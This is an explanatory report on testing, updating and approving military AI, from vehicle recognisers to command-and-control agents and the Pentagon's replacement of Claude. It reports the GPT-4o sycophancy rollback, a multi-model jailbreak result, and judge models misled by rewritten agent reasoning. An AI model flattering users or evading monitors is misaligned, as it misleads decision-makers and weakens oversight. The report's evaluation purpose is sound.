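λ (lambda) sets how much weight developers give to keeping correct the cases the old model got right. A higher value produces fewer regressions but can reduce the update's accuracy gain. For the recogniser, developers could apply the extra penalty only to ambulances and other protected vehicles. The method can protect only cases in the training data, so it doesn't replace testing on new cases.

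### From the change record to the rollback

Before testing, the programme needs a record of any changes to the weights, training images, labels, thresholds, image processing and the onboard computer's software. The Pentagon's rules for writing code with AI already require a similar record. According to MeriTalk, that record must also list the significant datasets. Such records would miss changes that nobody reported, such as a camera supplier's new brightness setting or a vendor's unannounced change to a commercial model.

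Testers then rerun a fixed set of tests on both versions, including tests for every serious failure the force has seen. Fixed tests are good at finding lost abilities, but they can't detect failures in conditions they leave out, and developers gradually learn to build models that do well on them. Testers should compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the version that passed operational testing. Otherwise, if a programme lets each update lose up to one point of accuracy, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points without any of them failing the check.

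An updated model needs separate tests under the conditions that prompted the update. If developers retrained the recogniser because of snow, testers need snow images that the developers never saw. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a set of proposed practices for governments (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation), recommends testing before every redeployment to a different operational environment. It allows tests of a periodic update to differ in depth and breadth from those before the first deployment. Results on recent snow images are still weak evidence of how the model will handle the next camouflage the enemy tries.

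In the next step, often called shadow mode, the new version processes live video alongside the old one, but analysts see only the old version's labels. This leaves people much less to check. In the example of 1,000 vehicles, the versions give different labels for the 100 that only one gets right, and perhaps for some of the 50 that both get wrong. People therefore need to identify at most 150 vehicles to learn which version is better, though they would miss any mistake that the two versions share. Shadow mode also can't show how analysts would react to the new labels. Nor can it show what the drone would have filmed if operators had followed up the new version's detections, because the old version's detections influence where they send it. A small drone may lack the computing power for two models, so developers can instead run the new one on recorded video afterwards.

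Releasing the update to a few units first, as discussed earlier for new systems, tests the analysts as well as the model. This works best if the programme chooses the units at random, since volunteers may be more skilled or enthusiastic than the rest. The force will be running both versions for a time, though, and if headquarters combines their outputs, a score of 0.8 from one may not mean the same as 0.8 from the other. The proposed practices recommend testing updates with the older components and platforms they will work alongside.

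The programme should decide before the release what results would stop it. Suppose the old version mislabels 10 percent of ambulances, and auditors will check 30 ambulances in the units that have the new version. The programme agrees to stop if the new version gets seven or more wrong:

| True share of ambulances mislabelled | Chance of stopping the release |
|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 3% |
| 20% | 39% |
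| 40% | 98% |

This limit will almost certainly catch a collapse in performance, but it will probably miss a doubling of the error rate. A lower limit would catch more bad updates but also block more good ones. With one ambulance in every 500 vehicles, finding 30 means looking through about 15,000 vehicles, so the programme may have to search for ambulances deliberately.

A stopping limit works only if someone collects the results. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, published in October, of officials from 10 military AI projects. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small, at 10 of more than 300 projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage. But officials who wait until after release to decide on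 monitoring will have no way to apply a stopping limit at first.

The last safeguard is a working rollback. The force has to keep the old weights along with the matching thresholds, software and settings, and practise restoring them. A drone that stores the previous version on board can return to it without a connection. But a rollback doesn't undo what the new version has already done. If the recogniser has put ambulances on a target list, someone must find and remove those entries. Analysts who have adapted to the new version also have to return to their old habits.

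Even a carefully tested update may need to be rolled back. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of release because the updated model flattered users excessively. Its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. OpenAI could restore the old version quickly because the model ran on servers it controlled, but an army could not quickly restore an old model on thousands of disconnected drones.

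### The X-62A test aircraft

Software can change very often without obvious danger if people closely supervise each version. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested machine-learning programs that flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter operated by the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In April 2024, DARPA announced that the team had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. In September 2023, the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

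The team increased the difficulty gradually, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to attacks in which the aircraft flew towards each other. Pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, so if a new version behaved badly, they would see it within seconds and could switch the AI off and take over. According to DARPA, they never had to do so during the dogfights.

The flights are good evidence that a skilled team can change and fly such software quickly, but poor evidence that any one version was reliable. The software kept changing, and even if all 21 flights had used the same version and succeeded, they would show only that it was at least about 87 percent reliable, at 95 percent confidence. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing warns that rapid changes make it harder to draw general conclusions from particular tests. The number of changed lines also doesn't measure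 how much the learned behaviour changed, since retraining can alter millions of weights without changing any code.

A fielded vehicle recogniser has no safety pilot. The analyst may look at each label for a few seconds and never learn which ones were wrong. To update a targeting model as often as the X-62A's software, a force would need a way to notice mistakes and stop their effects as quickly and reliably as a safety pilot can.

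### When a change needs new approval

An updated model that passes its tests may still need new approval. For US weapons, the main policy is the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which the June memorandum ordered to be revised. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary of the memorandum, warned that the revision could radically change the American approach. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the one to consult.

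Under the Department of Defense directive, most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive does not define "substantially". Retraining on more images from the same summer operation would probably not require new approval, while adding a new class of target probably would. Retraining for snow might, depending on whether the first approval covered winter. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

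The directive's testing rules are broader, requiring that any change made after initial operational testing be tested to show it has not degraded "critical safety features". If DOT&E directs it, each new or revised operating state (a condition the system can be in) also needs its own tests. These rules suit conventional software better than a learned model. A retrained recogniser that starts to mislabel ambulances as military trucks may have the same operating states as before. The safety tests would catch the change if the programme counted recognising protected vehicles as a critical safety feature, but the directive doesn't define that term either.

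The directive also treats slow updating as a danger. Before fielding, tests must show that developers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but passing such tests does not show that a correction will leave the rest of the system working as before.

Software that only recommends targets may fall outside these rules, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the US think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the revised directive defined it that way, updates to such software could need the same testing as changes to a missile.

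Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It does not specify when a software update makes a weapon "new". In 2006, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states to also review existing weapons after modifying them. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its directive requires legal reviews of planned modifications to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

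A full legal review of every small update would be slow and mostly pointless, since a lawyer can learn little from a list of changed weights. A more practical rule would require a new review when an update might affect the evidence that the original review relied on. For example, if lawyers approved a weapon partly because it mistook no more than 1 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones, they should review any update that might raise that rate. This requires the original review to state the figure and testers to measure it again.

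On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed an order that limits repeat safety reviews of weapons that shoot down drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that once a weapon has passed a safety review, the armed services may not review it again in the same configuration and for the same use, unless an important change has made it dangerous in some new way. Avoiding duplicate reviews of an identical weapon saves time with little downside, but the order's effect on updated models depends on what officials count as a change. If "configuration" includes the model version, an update would allow a new review. If officials use the word only for hardware, someone must first show that the update creates a new risk, which may be impossible without the tests that a review would require.

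The order also speeds up legal reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says lawyers should finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A model updated weekly would already have a newer version by then. Hegseth reissued the order in November as a "corrected copy", according to Vincent, so its final wording may differ from these accounts.

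### Lugo and Davis on the gaps in US guidance

Even where a rule exists, a programme office has to know what to write in its plans. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (June 2026), Lugo and Davis checked whether official guidance told the office what to do, by taking two invented programmes through the planning phase of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They invented the programmes because real ones are hard to compare, since they take years and many of their documents are internal. One, the "Targeting AI" mentioned earlier, combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets. The other is ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

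They judged the guidance on five subjects and rated it explicit, partial or absent for each:

| Subject | Rating for Targeting AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents that an office might overlook |
| Data | Partial | Minimum standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, weights and settings |
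| Management after fielding | Partial | Triggers for retraining and renewed approval, and a standard for detecting drift |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required plan or review before development goes ahead |

The same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps come from using learned models and not just from vague rules for all software.

Without a link between each release and its data, an office might be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a software attack, poisoned training data or a faulty component from a supplier. It also couldn't be confident that a rollback restored a version known to work. The missing triggers create what Lugo and Davis call "procedural flattening," in which an office may handle a major model change as an ordinary software update and skip the checks that a learned model needs. A new set of weights can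 look like a routine patch in a version log even if it changes thousands of labels.

The guidance is better on contracts. Lugo and Davis credit a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office with supporting rollback, continued testing after purchase, and performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment. But the memorandum exempts AI in national security systems, which would normally include targeting software. A military programme can copy the memorandum's terms into a contract but probably doesn't have to, so the guidance for such programmes may be weaker than their rating suggests.

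The study is also limited because one person assigned all the ratings, so nobody knows whether a second expert would agree. Lugo and Davis covered only planning and collected the documents in November 2025, before the AI strategy of January 2026 and the directives that followed. They therefore show that a major model change could pass as an ordinary update, but not how often this happens. Undefined terms in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons make the risk more plausible.

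One proposal is for each programme's support plan to state what will trigger monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed approval. Another is to create a separate branch for AI within the process for buying software, so that offices don't have to piece together the rules from many documents.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators already let some manufacturers get the rules for an update approved in advance. A company that sells AI software for reading medical scans may want to retrain it regularly, but applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each major change would take time. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The company can then make changes covered by the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

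Under the FDA's final guidance for AI software, issued in December 2024, a company's plan for updates should have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

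A plan for the vehicle recogniser might look like this:

- **Allowed:** retraining on new images from the approved region, with the same camera and the same four labels.
- **Required:** a paired test against both the current version and the one that passed operational testing, on images the developers have never seen.
- **Limits:** no fall in overall accuracy, and no more than one new error among 300 ambulances that the old version got right.
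- **Excluded:** new labels, new regions, and any use in which the recogniser selects targets without an analyst.

The Pentagon's directive also lets one approval cover later variants, but officials have to decide afterwards whether a variant is substantially different. With a plan like this, they would make most of that decision before anyone was under pressure to release the update. Developers would also know in advance which test images to collect, although finding 300 ambulances would be hard.

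The medical system does not transfer completely to military AI. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates and can keep a device off the market, while a military department may be the buyer, user and judge of the same model. Hospitals can often compare a scan with a later diagnosis, but armies seldom learn what was in every vehicle. An enemy may also change its appearance to deceive the software, which a tumour does not do. A plan can cover snow because winter is predictable. If the enemy starts to move soldiers in white delivery vans, developers may need new labels or new sources of information that no plan covered, and the update would have to go through the slower review.

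## Can general-purpose models and AI agents be tested in the same way?

The same tests work only in part for general-purpose models and AI agents. Testers can compare a language model's answers with correct ones and count the errors, as they do with the vehicle recogniser. But most of the methods described so far depend on the force knowing what the training data contain, what the model is for and when someone changes it. A force that buys a commercial language model may know none of this. If it builds an agent on the model, the agent's behaviour can change even while the model stays the same.

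### What the buyer doesn't know or control

The recogniser has one task and four possible labels, while a language model accepts any text and produces more text. The same product may summarise a report and draft a plan of attack, so it has no single error rate. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a public test of how often models invent answers. Leading models did so on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, and on up to 94 percent of questions about things that don't exist. Newer models may do better, but when results vary this much, a good score on one kind of question is weak evidence about another.

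Vendors seldom let buyers inspect the training data. Without access, a buyer can't calculate which combinations of conditions the data cover or rule out that they include questions from a public test. Many agencies don't receive a copy of the model either. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that agencies buy AI as a service, in which the vendor supplies outputs on an ongoing basis. A vendor that runs the model itself can change it between testing and use.

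An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it work through a task in many steps. The program gives the model tools, such as a database search or a link to a sensor, and a memory that lasts from one session to the next. If each step succeeded 99 percent of the time and the steps were independent, a 50-step task would succeed about 61 percent of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup>). In practice, each step depends on earlier ones, because the output of one is the input of the next. An early mistake may spoil everything after it, or a later step may correct it. Testers therefore have to measure how often the agent completes whole tasks.

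### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence existing test methods can justify in AI agents that help commanders direct their forces. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a project in which such agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing.

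The researchers screened 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO guidance, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed a dozen experts for 30 to 60 minutes each. For each practice, they worked out what has to be true of a system for the test result to mean anything. This gave them eight assumptions in four groups:

| Group | What ordinary tests assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
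|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | It puts together new sequences of actions |
| | Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to search |
| | The list of tools and connections is fixed | Units connect new ones after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process | Small differences grow from step to step |
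| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory grows with use |
| | The goal stays the same | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Parts that work alone also work together | One agent's free text becomes another's input |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | It acts too fast, or in ways the operator can't follow |

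Safety tests of individual models can badly underestimate the risk of combining them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output from a combination of two models 43 percent of the time, although each model alone complied with less than 3 percent of such attempts.

The review's main point is about assurance cases, which consist of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument for why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in the field. Richard and colleagues think agents mostly weaken the last of these, the argument. A programme can have a precise claim and thousands of good test results and still be wrong about how the system will perform in the field, because the unit no longer uses the system that testers examined. The same gap between test and field existed when testers used summer images to approve a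 recogniser for winter. They could have closed it before fielding by adding images of snow, whereas an agent can open a new gap after fielding through normal use.

### An agent that keeps the map of the sea

In one of the review's scenarios, an agent maintains a shared map of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. It combines data from surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports. It looks for gaps in the map and requests data from whichever source seems most likely to fill them. When the watch changes, the new officers inherit the map and what the agent has stored.

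Suppose an acoustic sensor picks up a faint engine noise on the first night. The agent compares it with earlier reports and stores the note "contact 14: fishing boat". The next watch sees a fishing boat on the map, with no sign that this is a guess. Because the contact now has a label, the agent stops asking the patrol aircraft to check it. A week later, the agent labels a similar noise a fishing boat too, partly because of the first note.

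After a month, the agent may behave quite differently from the one that passed the tests, although its weights, software and tools are the same. Each stored note changes the agent's supporting data, so it is in effect a small, undeclared model update. Configuration records show no change, and no rule requires a new test. Erasing the memory every night would restore the tested system but remove the continuity between watches that the navy wanted.

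A better remedy is to label each note as an observation or an inference, with its source and time. Richard and colleagues report that developers rarely record this. Trials that always start with an empty memory show only how the agent performs on its first day, so testers can also run the same cases with an empty memory, a week's memory and a month's, keeping everything else constant.

The agent's choice of sources also makes test results harder to interpret. If the agent responds to simulated bad weather by consulting different sensors and then produces a worse map, testers can't easily tell whether the weather or the change of sensors made it worse.

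### Narrower claims that expire

No test could support the claim that this agent "keeps an accurate map". Richard and colleagues argue that testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature. For the naval agent, these might be:

- It only advises, in one sea area, using a listed set of sensors.
- In at least 95 percent of test runs, it consults two independent sources before it identifies a ship.
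- A separate program blocks it from marking a contact as hostile without an officer's approval.
- In 20 runs of the same case from the same starting memory, its maps differ by no more than a stated amount.

The block on hostile labels is the easiest of these to trust, because it works whatever the model produces. But programmers can enforce only rules they can state exactly, and "don't mislead the commander" is too vague. Checking whether the agent consulted two sources requires reading its record of steps, and developers often give that job to another language model, which is risky. In one study the review cites, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judging model's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.

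Even a narrow claim can go out of date, so Richard and colleagues propose that test evidence should expire under set conditions, with a named owner responsible for each condition. The simplest condition is a date. Others could be a new model version, an added tool, another agent joining the system or a memory larger than any that testers tried. Officials would then have to keep renewing the decision to field the agent. The researchers don't say how much change should end an approval, which they call a primary unresolved issue.

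Testers can detect such a change by keeping a frozen copy of the agent, with the model, settings and memory they approved, and regularly giving both versions the same sample of real inputs. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy differ from each other on 12 of 200 inputs, while the agent in the field differs from the copy on 30. So large a gap would rarely occur by chance, so the memory has probably changed the agent's behaviour. The change may be an improvement, since memory is supposed to help, and people have to examine the 30 cases to find out. As in shadow mode, the comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

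A bad change to an agent's memory is harder to undo than a bad change to the recogniser. Restoring last week's memory discards everything useful the agent has stored since. Deleting only the wrong note may not be enough, because the agent may have copied it into summaries or passed it to other agents.

The review identifies plausible weaknesses but doesn't measure how often they cause failures. The researchers inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, and ran no experiments. They found their interviewees through personal contacts. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The review also doesn't assess human supervision, on which the Pentagon's assurances partly rest. The figure of 240 practices shows how much guidance the researchers read, not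 how many methods failed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT that year, although the update had looked good in standard tests and a small trial with users. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

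OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company said the changes together had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the measured results over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

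The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. A model that pleases people will do well in both the training and the trial. The recogniser had a similar problem when the same people labelled the training and test images.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the fault was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, a hidden set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

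OpenAI could spot the fault in two days because it had many users and could watch how they reacted. A classified network has far fewer users, and staff officers may not complain about a model that agrees with them. A military tester could test for this fault by giving the model the same intelligence twice, once with a note that the commander expects an attack and once with a note that he doesn't. If the assessment changes with the commander's opinion, the model is unsafe for assessing intelligence.

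### Replacing Claude on classified networks

In 2026, during a war, the Pentagon changed the language model inside systems already in use. Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, was the first language model approved for classified military networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, Hegseth ordered a six-month phase-out of Claude on 27 February and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

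CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that a 6 March memo gave commanders 180 days to remove the technology. The department's chief information officer could grant exemptions only for critical missions with no workable alternative. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of a contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, which made the deadline look very tight. Some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. The Maven Smart System contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

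Those prompts matter for testing because a prompt that works with one model can fail with another. For example, a workflow might prompt a model for coordinates and pass them to a mapping program. If a replacement model rounds the coordinates or puts longitude first, the result may look fine but be wrong. Testers would have to check the whole workflow as well as the model's answers.

By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and Maven had switched "months ago". On 5 October, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's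 products. The BBC's sources said Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. This fits poorly with Michael's account of Maven's switch, unless the remaining uses were outside Maven or in parts of it that he did not count.

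If the October statement is accurate, the whole change took just over seven months, less than the contractor estimated. No public evidence shows whether the department tested quickly, needed fewer new approvals than he expected or accepted more risk. The department has not published a comparison of the old and new models on the same tasks. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. A contractor had told Military Times in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These are anecdotes, and user approval is the kind of evidence that misled OpenAI.

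MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* describes two conflicting rulings in the continuing legal dispute, one for Anthropic in California on 27 August and one for the Pentagon in Washington on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer was narrower than the October statement and leaves open whether the department uses Claude for anything else.

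The Washington ruling also dealt with who controls a model's versions. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also gave weight to Anthropic's restrictions and to tasks the model had refused. Changing vendors doesn't remove this technical influence, because any vendor that trains and updates its own model has it.

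Michael argues that relying on a single model was a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, because the best model keeps changing. Using several models also makes it less likely that every system fails in the same way at once, but it requires more testing. If eight vendors each released a new version every three months, the department would have to test 32 versions a year, and it wants to be able to deploy each within 30 days.

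### What a buyer can test without the training data

A buyer gains most from building its own set of tasks, based on the work its staff will do and with answers that experts have checked. The set should include questions about military units that don't exist, questions that the supplied reports don't answer, legitimate requests the model might refuse, and documents containing hidden instructions to the model. As with any independent test set, the buyer should keep the tasks secret from the vendor and add new ones regularly.

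Testers should run each task several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of 1,000 attempts correctly, in ten runs of 100 tasks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of errors | Always fails the same 10 tasks | Fails any task one time in ten |
| Correct over all attempts | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks correct in all ten runs | 90 | About 35 |
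| Correct if staff take the majority of three runs | 90% | About 97% |

The force can find out which tasks Model A fails and stop using it for them, but repeating a failed request doesn't help. Model B can fail any task on a single try, though asking it three times catches most errors if they are independent. Repeated attempts at the same task, like video frames of one truck, are not independent trials, so Model A's 1,000 attempts provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones.

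These results apply to one version, so the buyer needs a contract that lets it freeze that version during testing and use. The frozen version should include the weights, system prompt, filters, settings and tools, and for an agent, a saved copy of its starting memory, because a vendor could make a model worse without changing its weights. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery on that Sunday night by changing only the system prompt. A frozen model also becomes outdated, and the vendor may stop supporting it, so the contract should set how long the old version stays available after a new one arrives.

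The vendor should have to give notice of every change, including ones it considers minor, and allow the buyer enough time to test the old and new versions on the same tasks. The buyer can also run a small fixed set of tasks every day, which may reveal changes the vendor didn't announce. GAO found that the Defense Department and three other agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, including which contract terms on testing and data rights had worked, and all four agreed to start doing so.

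Testing a model on a set of tasks doesn't fully make up for being unable to inspect its training data, because the results apply only to similar tasks. If the set contains no intercepted messages in a particular dialect, the buyer can't check the training data to see whether the model learned it. The buyer has to test the model on that dialect or not use it for those messages.

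## Which checkpoints could stop a failure, and who can enforce them?

A test can stop a failure only if someone must act on a bad result. Patriot crews saw their identification equipment fail in exercises before 2003, but nobody was required to act. A checkpoint creates that duty by letting a program proceed only if the evidence supports it.

### Nine checkpoints

The table applies the tests and audits described so far to the vehicle recogniser. It is a proposal, not an official procedure, and its numerical limits are examples.

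| Checkpoint | Question | Evidence | Limit that stops progress | Owner | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Where, when and against what must it work? | Written operating envelope | An unstated season, place or target | Military customer | Nobody asked for winter |
| Data acceptance | Do the images cover the envelope? | Coverage counts, audit of labels | Fewer than 300 separate encounters in a required condition | Programme manager | No snow images, wrong labels |
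| Developmental test | Does the model work in each condition? | Subgroup accuracy on images from other flights | Accuracy below 90% in a required condition | Government test team | Poor accuracy in snow |
| Operational test | Can typical analysts do the job with it? | Trials at a realistic pace, with planted errors | Analysts miss more than a set share of planted errors | Independent tester | Mistakes that look plausible |
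| Fielding decision | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Assurance case, legal review | A claim without evidence, unless the order restricts use to match | Senior official outside the programme | Gaps between earlier checks |
| Monitoring | Does it still work? | Monthly audit of 200 random vehicles | More than 24 errors, or no audit | Headquarters of the units using it | Drift |
| Update | Has the new version lost anything? | Paired test against the old version | More than one new error among 300 ambulances | Programme manager, with the tester's agreement | Regression |
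| Redeployment | Does the new theatre differ from the tested conditions? | Comparison with test data, then a local trial | A common local condition that no test covered | Theatre commander | Distribution shift |
| Withdrawal | Would units do better without it? | Audit of the model and of analysts working alone | The model does worse than the alternative | Theatre commander | A failing model that units keep out of habit |

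The programme has to write down each check's limit before the results arrive, as it does with the stopping limits for an update. It also helps if whoever is responsible for a check gains nothing when the system passes, which is why people outside the programme run the operational test and make the fielding decision.

Data acceptance is easy to neglect because a dataset can look complete if no one counts what is in it. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* summarises a civilian example, GAO's audit of a US Department of Homeland Security AI tool that detects personal information. The department fully followed four of 11 key practices and partly followed five. It did not follow the other two, which were documenting where the data came from and assessing whether the data were reliable.

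### Following the missing winter through the table

Suppose the military customer asks for a recogniser that works all year round, and the developers deliver only images from summer flights. A coverage count shows no images of snow, so the programme manager refuses the delivery. If this happens in January, pilots can film snowy roads the same week, but in April they may have to wait until December or find images from a colder region.

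If the manager accepts the images anyway, developmental testers will notice the gap if they report accuracy by condition, because they will have no figure for snow, but not if they report only an average. The operational test may also take place in summer, but the testers can list winter as untested in their report. The official who approves fielding can then restrict the recogniser to snow-free ground. If everyone misses the gap, it will show up when the recogniser is first used in snow.

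If the force's recognisers labelled 2,000 vehicles a day, 60 percent of them in snow, and accuracy in snow were 30 percent instead of 92, there would be 744 extra wrong labels for each day the failure went undetected.

| When someone notices | What the repair takes | Extra wrong labels by then |
|---|---|---|
| Data acceptance | Winter images | None |
| Developmental test | Winter images, retraining and a repeated test | None |
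| Operational test | All of these and a second trial with analysts | None |
| Three days after the first snow | A ban on use in snow, then all of these | About 2,200 |
| 30 days after the first snow | All of these, and a search for wrong entries in target lists | About 22,300 |

Most of the wrong labels would do no harm. Some would confuse an armoured vehicle with a military truck, and analysts would correct others. But if one in 1,000 led to a strike on the wrong vehicle, a 30-day delay would mean about 22 such strikes. Units should stop using the recogniser during the delay, because it would get about 45 percent of all vehicles wrong, compared with 16 percent for analysts working alone in the earlier example.

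A mistake in the requirement is harder to catch than a mistake in the data. If the customer had asked only for a recogniser that works "in the northern region", the coverage count, the tests and the fielding decision would all have been based on a description that didn't mention snow.

The redeployment check covers cases where nobody made a mistake at first, such as the earlier example of a force that wants to use a desert-trained model in the Arctic.

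### Why three checks may be no better than one

Suppose each of three checks misses 20 percent of serious faults. If the checks are independent, the share of faults that gets past all three is

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

This figure is far too low if all three checks rely on the same flawed test set. If the test images contain no snow, the developer, the tester and the approving official will all miss the snow fault. In the worst case, all three miss the same faults and 20 percent get through, as with a single check.

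Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let *b* be the share of serious faults that the shared images cannot reveal, and *m* the share of the other faults that each check misses. Each check still misses 20 percent overall, so

*b* + (1 − *b*)*m* = 0.20,

and with *k* checks, the share of faults that gets past all of them is

*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*<sup>k</sup>.

| Faults the shared images hide | Get past three checks | Get past five checks |
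|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

When 10 percent of faults don't show up in the shared images, two more checks on those images catch almost none of the remaining faults. One extra check on separately collected images, which also misses 20 percent of faults but independently of the other checks, would cut the share of missed faults from 10.1 percent to about 2 percent. A programme with money for one more review should therefore usually spend it on new images.

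Checks can share other weaknesses, such as the same simulator, vendor summary or deadline. Reviewers may also relax because they know others will look. If this raised each reviewer's miss rate from 20 to 50 percent, three independent checks would let 12.5 percent of faults through.

A check stops a fault only if someone acts on the finding. If a check finds 80 percent of faults but officials ignore half of its findings, it stops only 40 percent. Even with three such checks, all fully independent, about 22 percent of the faults (0.6³) would still reach the field.

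### Who can stop a system

| Who | Power to stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Can refuse a delivery or hold back a release | Superiors judge the manager on schedule and cost |
| Independent tester | Can reject a test plan or report that a system is unfit | Usually doesn't make the fielding decision |
| Legal adviser | Can advise that a weapon or an attack would be unlawful | Doesn't command, and relies on figures from the testers |
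| Commander | Can stop using the system the same day | Sees few of its errors and may have no other way to do the work |
| Legislature | Can ban a system, withhold money or demand a report first | Acts slowly, and learns much of what it knows from the department |

Only the commander can stop a fielded system within hours. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also imposes a duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as customary law, which would bind states that have not ratified the protocol, including the United States. But the duty applies only to the attack in question, so it requires a commander to cancel a strike on an ambulance but not to withdraw the model that labelled the ambulance a military truck.

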